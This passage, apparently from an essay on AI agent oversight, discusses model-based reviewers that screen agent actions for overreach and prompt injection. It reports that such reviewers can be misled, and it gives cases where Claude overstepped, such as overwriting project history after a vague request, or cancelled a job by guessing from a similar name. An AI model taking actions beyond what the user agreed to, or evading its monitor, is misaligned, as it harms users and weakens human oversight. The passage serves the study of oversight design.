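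There is good evidence that model review protects against harm. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of prompt injections in the main attack categories. They also found ways to mislead it, and they don't expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

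Anthropic's reviewer tries to apply something close to designation. When a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, the rules called for blocking the action because the user might have meant another job. The reviewer has to infer what the user meant from their words, and it makes most of its mistakes doing this. If the user had clicked on the job in a list, the reviewer would not have had to infer which one they meant.

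Review by a model can also be safer than review by a tired person and still not count as human oversight. Someone who sees three of 10,000 actions doesn't know what the others were and can't refuse them. In Yan's study, the model was more useful as a filter. It removed eight harmless prompts and left all the overreach for participants to judge, and they blocked nearly as much of it as participants who answered every prompt.

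Combining these methods would let the user save attention for the choices that matter most. In the worked example, the user could pick the report to edit, give the agent read-only access to the folder with the other files, and pick Jo as a recipient. If the linked spreadsheet is in that folder, the agent can read it without asking. The same would be true of the salary spreadsheet, so it should be stored elsewhere. The agent would then interrupt the user only once, to have them pick Sam's address.
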